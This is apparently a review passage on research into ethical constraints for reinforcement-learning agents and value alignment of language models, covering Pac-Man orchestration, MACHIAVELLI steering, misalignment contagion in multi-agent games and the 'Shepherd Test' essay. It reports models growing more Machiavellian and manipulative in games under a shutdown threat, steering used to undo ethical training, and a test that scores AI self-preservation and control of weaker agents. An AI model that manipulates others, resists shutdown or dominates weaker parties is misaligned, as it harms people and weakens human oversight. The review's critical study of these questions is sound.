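*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to reinforcement learning, which is used for tasks such as games, where each choice affects the next situation. Ritesh Noothigattu was at Carnegie Mellon University, and the eight other authors, including Rossi and Mattei, were at IBM. A shorter version, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, appeared at IJCAI in 2019.

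The researchers used the arcade game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each of 97 dots and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses one point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Eating either of two capsules scares the two ghosts for a while, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers chose "do not eat ghosts" as the constraint, which their three-part system had to learn from examples of play.

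**The reward policy** comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's score. It averaged 1,676 points over 100 games, out of a maximum of about 2,170.

The constraint policy comes from inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm counts how often certain events happen in the demonstrations and searches for rewards under which the best policy would produce similar counts. From 100 demonstrations, it learned a weight of −971 for eating a ghost, compared with −234 for losing, +55 for winning and +3 for a dot. A policy trained on these rewards averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most about 1,370.

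**The orchestrator** is a contextual bandit whose two arms are the two policies. At every step it picks one of them to make the next move. Its context is the distance to the nearest scared ghost, plus a constant. It learns from the reward

$$\lambda\,(r^C+\gamma V^C)+(1-\lambda)\,(r^R+\gamma V^R)$$

where $r^R$ is the game's reward for the move and $r^C$ is the learned constraint reward. $V^R$ and $V^C$ are the long-term values of the next state under the two policies, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The designer sets $\lambda$, which plays the part of $1-\sigma_{\text{online}}$.

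With $\lambda$ at 0.215 or less, the agent ate many ghosts, and at 0.22 or more it ate almost none. A simple calculation puts the change near there. After the paper's rescaling, eating a ghost loses about 930 in constraint reward and earns 200 in the game, and the two balance at $\lambda=200/1130$, or 0.18. Again, a large enough game reward can outweigh the constraint. If a ghost were worth 1,000 points, the same calculation would favor eating it even at $\lambda=0.4$.

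For moderate values above the jump, the orchestrator learned to use the constraint policy whenever a ghost was scared and the reward policy otherwise. An observer can see at every step which policy is in control, which is why the researchers combined the two goals at this stage instead of adding up the rewards or pooling the demonstrations earlier. Knowing which policy is in control does not explain why it chose a particular move.

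Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons why the agent shouldn't use the constraint policy all the time, even though that policy hardly ever ate ghosts. People may be good at showing what not to do but poor at scoring points. The agent may find better combinations than its teachers did. Demonstrations may also be missing for situations that are dangerous or too dull to record.

Pac-Man is a poor test of these reasons, though they are plausible. The researchers took the demonstrations from a program they had trained on the score, with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. The program was therefore already good at the game, and orchestration could add at most about 100 points to the constraint policy's average without breaking the rule. The researchers also supplied "ghosts eaten" as one of the four events for the algorithm to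 weigh, so it did not have to discover that the rule was about eating ghosts.

### Learned constraints and written norms

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) discuss both IBM systems in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They object that learning from human behavior aligns an agent with human habits, which may not be ethical, and leaves it with no explicit norms to reason about. They also cite Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz's criticism that inverse reinforcement learning cannot infer that some norms are binding, such as the norm that a robot sent to buy something should never steal it, however convenient that would be.

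The point about habits applies mainly to Pac-Man. Random slips by a demonstrator tend to average out, but the algorithm would treat a consistent bad habit as part of the goal. In the film system, the teacher instead judges the agent's choices, and people can condemn things they do themselves. The point about binding norms applies to both systems, because both trade violations against rewards.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also use a weighted sum, but they calculate how large the ethical weight must be for every optimal policy to obey the norms. In their test, an agent on its way to work finds garbage in its path and should take it to a bin instead of throwing it at a passer-by. Any weight above 7 was enough. But the designer must first state the norm and work out the possible trade-offs between the two rewards, which is far easier in a small game than in a film service.

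Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the learned constraint with a written one and tested it on the same Pac-Man maze. They argue that the orchestrator's ethical reasoning remains partly implicit, that the orchestrator cannot justify its choices, and that it may not stay transparent with a more complex set of norms. In their system, a theorem prover checks every possible move against the norms and removes the forbidden ones, and an ordinary reward policy chooses among the rest. If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor picks the least bad one.

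| System | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Noothigattu and colleagues: constraint policy alone | 1,269 | 0.03 |
| Neufeld and colleagues: reward policy alone | 1,504 | 1.70 |
| The same policy with the norm "eat no ghosts" | 1,212 | 0.00 |
| The same policy with the norm "eat no blue ghosts" | 1,414 | 0.80 (0.01 blue) |

The supervisor complied fully over 100 games but scored slightly lower than the learned constraint policy. Its greater advantage is that the designer can change the norm without retraining the agent, as in the last row. But someone has to write the norms and translate them into terms the program can use. Even "eat no ghosts" needed extra rules for each direction of movement. The supervisor also missed cases where Pac-Man swallowed a capsule and a ghost in the same move, since the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the rules. The orchestrator's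 switching rule has the same gap, because the reward policy is in control at that moment.

### Steering reward-trained agents, 2025–2026

Work on written norms has continued. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies constraints from a logic of obligation when a reward-maximizing agent improves its policy. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) combines a learning agent with a supervisor that uses formal argumentation to enforce norms. It also examines the unintended behavior that can arise when agents learn under norms.

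Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, question the common practice of treating morality as one more goal to include in an agent's reward. They complain that the criteria for calling such an agent moral are often unclear. They also draw on a philosophical distinction between good and bad, which come in degrees, and right and wrong, which do not. By that distinction, the IBM systems turn a judgment about right and wrong ("this film is not allowed") into a degree of good or bad.

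Weighted mixtures are still used. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) steer a reward-trained agent after training, with a rule much like the one for $\sigma_{\text{online}}$. The rule mixes the agent's action probabilities with those of classifiers that recognize, for example, killing or deception. They tested this on ten text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices. The table shows violations relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

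| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Reward-trained | 29.7 | 162 |
| Half reward policy, half classifier | 15.6 | 100 |
| Classifier only | 11.9 | 95 |
| Older method that penalizes harm during training | 27.7 | 106 |

Steering reduced violations by more than a third, but it also reduced points by about half. The older method reduced violations by nearly as much and lost only two points. Steering has the advantage of needing no retraining, so an operator can change the priorities at any time. This flexibility is also a risk, since Mujtaba and colleagues also used their method to undo an agent's ethical training.

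Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, point out that averages can hide rare but serious lapses. They trained agents in the survival game Craftax, where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. One agent maximized a weighted sum of reward and ethics. For another, the reward counted only as long as it killed no more than one animal per episode. The two earned similar average rewards (35.3 and 34.2), but the first exceeded that limit in 13.8% of episodes and the second in 0.4%.

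The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the weighted agent also killed more animals on average. A fairer comparison is with an agent that had to keep its average number of kills within a limit. That agent earned a reward of 34.3 and killed more than one animal in 1.3% of episodes. The IBM papers report only averages and totals, so the Pac-Man constraint policy's average of 0.03 ghosts per game could mean one ghost in each of three games out of 100, or three ghosts in a single game.

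## Value alignment of language models, 2024–2026

Bouneffouf's papers on language models mostly deal with several values at once, because a chatbot serves people who disagree about what is right. The film recommender and the Pac-Man agent of 2018 each had to obey only a single set of limits. His co-authors at IBM include Matthew Riemer and Kush Varshney, who also worked on the Pac-Man agent. He wrote two papers in 2026 with Yuanhong Wu and D. Frank Hsu of Fordham University in New York.

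### Fitting answers to a user's moral profile

Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, describe each user by a moral profile, a list of numbers $c_i$ for how strongly the user holds each value. If $r_i$ measures how well an answer respects value $i$, the best answer for that user has the highest weighted sum

$$\sum_i c_i\,r_i$$

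Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for care and 0.3 for authority, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. For a user who weights care at 0.8 and authority at 0.2, the first answer scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.48. If the weights are reversed, the second scores higher, 0.72 to 0.42.

When the system is asked a question, five moral agents each write an answer. The agents are language models, each fine-tuned for one of the five original values of moral foundations theory in psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. An aggregator, another language model, then reads the five answers and the user's profile and writes a single reply, without calculating the sum described above.

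The training data came from the Moral Integrity Corpus, which contains about 114,000 prompts and replies with moral annotations and human-revised answers. The researchers trained a classifier for each value and used its output as the reward for fine-tuning the agents. They trained the aggregator to reproduce the revised answers.

On 5,000 new questions, the care agent's answers conformed to its value with a probability of 96.7%, up from 74.7% before fine-tuning. The smallest gain was for fairness, from 85.2% to 92.4%. But the same classifiers supplied both the reward and the test scores, so people might not find the answers any more caring or fair. The classifiers also count neutral answers as good, so a bland reply can score well.

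The aggregator scored highest on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. This may be largely because it had learned the style of the corpus from 91,000 examples. A Llama model that merged the same agents' answers without this training scored lowest. The system is meant to adapt its answers to different moral profiles, but the researchers did not report whether changing the profile changes the answer in the right way.

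A version of the paper appeared at a signal-processing conference, ICASSP, in 2025. dblp also lists a demonstration system, *ComVas*, from IJCAI in 2024.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that when weights change with the context, the standard way of combining moral theories may choose an option that every theory ranks below another. This cannot happen if the same weights apply to both options, as they do with a fixed moral profile, but it could happen in a system that also adjusted the weights to each option's circumstances.

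Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, suggest avoiding many value conflicts by first narrowing what a model is for. Designers would decide whether it needs knowledge, skills or behaviors, whether these apply always or only in a certain context, and whether the audience is one person, a small group, a community or everyone. One example is a mental health counseling system that emphasizes individual therapy in the United States and family and community in China. Narrowing the scope should work well for tasks like applying a company's travel booking rules, but it would help less with counseling, where a patient and the patient's family may want different things even within one country.

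### Fusing the answers of five moral agents

In *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) split each of five agents' answers into single moral claims, because merging the complete answers can produce an incoherent result, as the agents may contradict one another. In one case, the care agent recommended promoting intelligence so that a child grows up healthy and prosperous. The program split this recommendation into three claims, about intelligence, health and prosperity.

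A classifier gives every claim five scores, one for each value. The researchers treat each value as a separate scoring system that ranks all the claims, and they combine these systems by averaging either the scores or the ranks. The two methods can choose different claims, as in this made-up example with two values.

| Claim | Care score (rank) | Fairness score (rank) | Average score | Average rank |
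|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.0 (1) | 0.8 (3) | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| X | 0.2 (2) | 1.0 (1) | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0.1 (3) | 0.9 (2) | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Z | 0.0 (4) | 0.0 (4) | 0.00 | 4.0 |

Claim W has the best average score, but X has the best average rank. Each method also has a weighted version, which depends on the systems' cognitive diversity. To calculate the cognitive diversity of two systems, the program sorts each one's scores from highest to lowest and compares the two lists position by position:

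$$CD(A,B)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f_A(i)-f_B(i)\bigr)^2}$$

Here $f_A(i)$ is the $i$-th highest score that system $A$ gives, and $n$ is the number of claims. In the example, the lists are 1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0, so the diversity is about 0.49.

This formula ignores which claim received which score. If care and fairness had the same four scores but ranked the claims in opposite orders, their cognitive diversity would still be zero. The formula measures how differently two systems spread out their scores, not their moral disagreement.

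Five systems form 26 groups of two or more, and each group can be fused in four ways. For each fusion method, Wu and his co-authors compared the 26 groups' chosen claims with the human-revised answer and kept the closest. A language model turned that claim into a reply, which they scored against the same human-revised answer. A chatbot in use would not have this answer, so the paper's results are probably too high.

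In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) repeat the fusion in several layers and rank pairs of claims instead of single claims.

1. Fuse all 26 groups in all four ways, which expands the five scoring systems to 104.
2. For each of the 104, calculate its average cognitive diversity from the others, and keep the five systems with the highest averages.
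3. Repeat both steps until the highest average falls below 0.05 or the process reaches six layers.
4. Average the ranks from the final five systems, and have a language model turn the top pair of claims into an answer.

Nearly half of the 11,375 test questions stopped at the second layer, and only 74 reached the sixth. Neither fusion method uses a moral profile, so both combine the values the same way regardless of who is asking.

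### What BERTScore can show about moral quality

The main measure in both fusion papers is BERTScore, which uses a language model to match the words of an answer with words of similar meaning in a reference answer. Unlike ROUGE, it gives credit for paraphrases.

| System | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Best single agent (loyalty) | 0.8663 |
| Five agents that debate for two rounds | 0.8698 |
| Contextual value alignment, best version | 0.8754 |
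| Random pair of claims, without fusion | 0.8827 |
| First fusion paper | 0.8849 |
| Multilayer paper, one layer only | 0.9007 |
| Multilayer paper, all layers | 0.9098 |

A high BERTScore means an answer resembles the reference, but is weak evidence that it is morally good. For example, "It is wrong to lie to a friend" and "It is not wrong to lie to a friend" would count as very similar. A sound answer with a different view from the reference would lose points. Scores also fall in a narrow range, since even unrelated English sentences often score above 0.8.

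Some of the improvement comes from shorter answers. The reference answers usually contain only one or two moral ideas, and even a random pair of claims scored higher than the earlier aggregator. Fusion added another 0.027 by choosing a better pair. When Wu and colleagues used the top two pairs instead of one, the score fell to 0.8936.

The multilayer method, as they describe it, no longer uses the reference answer. But for one question they work through in detail, the final score of 0.8659 is that of the best combination in the last layer, which can't be identified without the reference answer. If they calculated the overall result the same way, it is too high as well. The second layer had already reached 0.8659 on that question, so the next three layers did not improve the score.

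A more direct test used short stories in which people had labeled an action as clearly wrong or not. Here the method fused five ordinary text classifiers instead of moral agents. Fusion raised accuracy from 89.7% for the best single classifier to 93.3% for the best combination in the first layer. Additional layers did not help, and the best combination in the third and last layer reached 92.2%. Wu and colleagues write that human evaluation will be essential, because automatic measures miss parts of value alignment.

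### Misalignment contagion

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) studied how a model that behaves well at first may change as it interacts with other models. They ran more than 3,500 three-player games of prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt. In each of five rounds, the players chatted and then decided whether to cooperate with each opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 3 points each, while a player who betrayed a cooperator earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the instructions included a threat to shut down the lowest scorer.

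The researchers gave each player a persona through the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. The default prompt described a competitive player who follows the required format. For the benevolent persona, they added cooperation and honesty, and for the malicious one, they instructed the player to win by any means, including lying. In some games all three players had the default persona, and in others each had a different one.

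Before and after each game, the default player answered yes/no questions about twelve traits. Six were pro-social (such as agreeableness), four were anti-social (such as Machiavellianism), and two concerned risk. The score for each trait is the share of answers that fit it, from 0 to 1.

The researchers tried two remedies in the mixed games. One repeated the system prompt before every turn. The other also added statements of traits on which the model had scored above 0.85 before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness. The table gives the change in score for two of the traits.

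| Model and trait | All default | Mixed personas | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B: agreeableness | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: Machiavellianism | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: agreeableness | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: Machiavellianism | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B: agreeableness | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
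| Qwen2.5-72B: Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b: agreeableness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b: Machiavellianism | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The difference between the first two columns of figures is the evidence for contagion. That difference is clear for Llama and DeepSeek, but the mixed personas made almost no difference to Qwen or gpt-oss-120b. Three of Qwen's four anti-social scores fell after mixed games, though it also scored lower on interest in making allies. gpt-oss-120b scored higher on willingness to cooperate with other AI systems and slightly higher on willingness to manipulate people. Llama and DeepSeek changed even without a malicious player, so the competition or the long conversation must account for part of the effect.

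Chang and colleagues say the repeated prompt fails because it leaves out good traits that the model has without being told. A simpler explanation is that the prompt begins by describing the model as a competitive player, so repeating the prompt makes the model more competitive.

Restating the traits did better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. However, the added statements came from the same questionnaires used to measure the traits, and a model is likely to agree that it believes in kindness when its prompt already includes that statement. Counting how often the default player betrayed the others would be a better test. With three of the four models, players given the trait statements won more often than those given only the repeated prompt, but a player can win without being fair.

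More generally, a model's self-reports may reflect the role it has been playing and may not predict what it would do elsewhere. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their remedies change a model's underlying goals or only its surface behavior.

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behavior, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. They found a large gap between what models predict and what they do. In 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move, Mixtral 8x7B predicted 96.7% of the moves. A win earned one point, but the model's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, was 0.54 points per round, compared with 0.08 for a simple learning algorithm.

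A reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, played very well, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted only 63.7% of the moves. Riemer and colleagues conclude that benchmarks must let models interact with partners instead of only answering questions about them. Their paper appeared at ICML in 2025, and *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) cites it alongside EnactToM, a benchmark for functional theory of mind.

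### The Shepherd Test

Bouneffouf gives his most direct views on advanced AI in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025), an essay with Riemer and Varshney on how a superintelligent AI would treat weaker agents. It appears in the AAAI conference proceedings as *The Shepherd Test*.

They argue that alignment research usually assumes that humans control the AI, but that a far more intelligent AI might relate to other agents as humans relate to animals. People love their pets, eat livestock and experiment on animals under ethical rules. A shepherd protects the flock but sometimes has to kill a sheep. The essay treats the ability to manage such unequal relationships, and to reason about their ethics, as a sign of superintelligence.

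The proposed Shepherd Test checks whether an AI cares for weaker agents, controls them, and uses them for its own ends, and whether it justifies this ethically. The AI must also try to preserve itself, because the three researchers believe that moral choices have little weight for an agent with nothing to lose.

The essay describes a possible experiment but reports none. A household robot, rewarded only for how well the household runs, shares a home with a cleaning robot, a faulty toy robot and an artificial pet. It might free the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, confine it to save energy, or let the toy break down. An examiner would then ask the household robot to explain its choices.

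In the formal version, the AI receives scores from 0 to 1 for instrumental use, control, care and self-preservation, and passes if each score reaches its threshold. The threshold for care is moderate, and the other three are well above 0.5. If the thresholds were 0.4 for care and 0.8 for the rest, an AI that scored 0.5 for care and 0.9 for everything else would pass, but one that cared perfectly for weaker agents and never exploited them would fail.

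This conflicts with the essay's aim of protecting people. Bouneffouf and colleagues write that an AI that passes the test would avoid "domesticating" humans, and they suggest certifying systems as "Shepherd-compliant". But their formula rewards domination, which a safety certificate should rule out. The test makes more sense as a warning that an AI has become capable of domination. The essay also describes it as a potentially dangerous threshold, but a pass cannot be both a warning and a certificate of safety.

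The formula also omits ethical justification, which the essay calls crucial. It would be hard to measure because a language model's explanation can be convincing but have little to do with its actual reasoning, as Riemer and colleagues point out in the paper on theory of mind. The essay requires real deliberation and not just moral language, but it provides no way to distinguish the two.

Care is also hard to identify. The essay defines it as help that brings the AI no direct benefit, but freeing the cleaning robot improves the household's performance, which raises the main robot's reward. A better experiment would include cases where helping lowers that reward.

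Human treatment of animals is also a questionable model, since it includes factory farming, which the essay lists among the ethical problems. Giving an AI a drive to preserve itself, so that its choices have stakes, could make it resist being shut down. The essay acknowledges that such drives may conflict with ethical limits and points to research on corrigibility, which aims to make AI systems accept correction.

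Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, makes a similar comparison from the weaker party's point of view. Conitzer argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, setting aside whether it would obey them. Examiners in a Shepherd Test would face a related difficulty, because they would have to judge the moral reasoning of an AI far more intelligent than they are.
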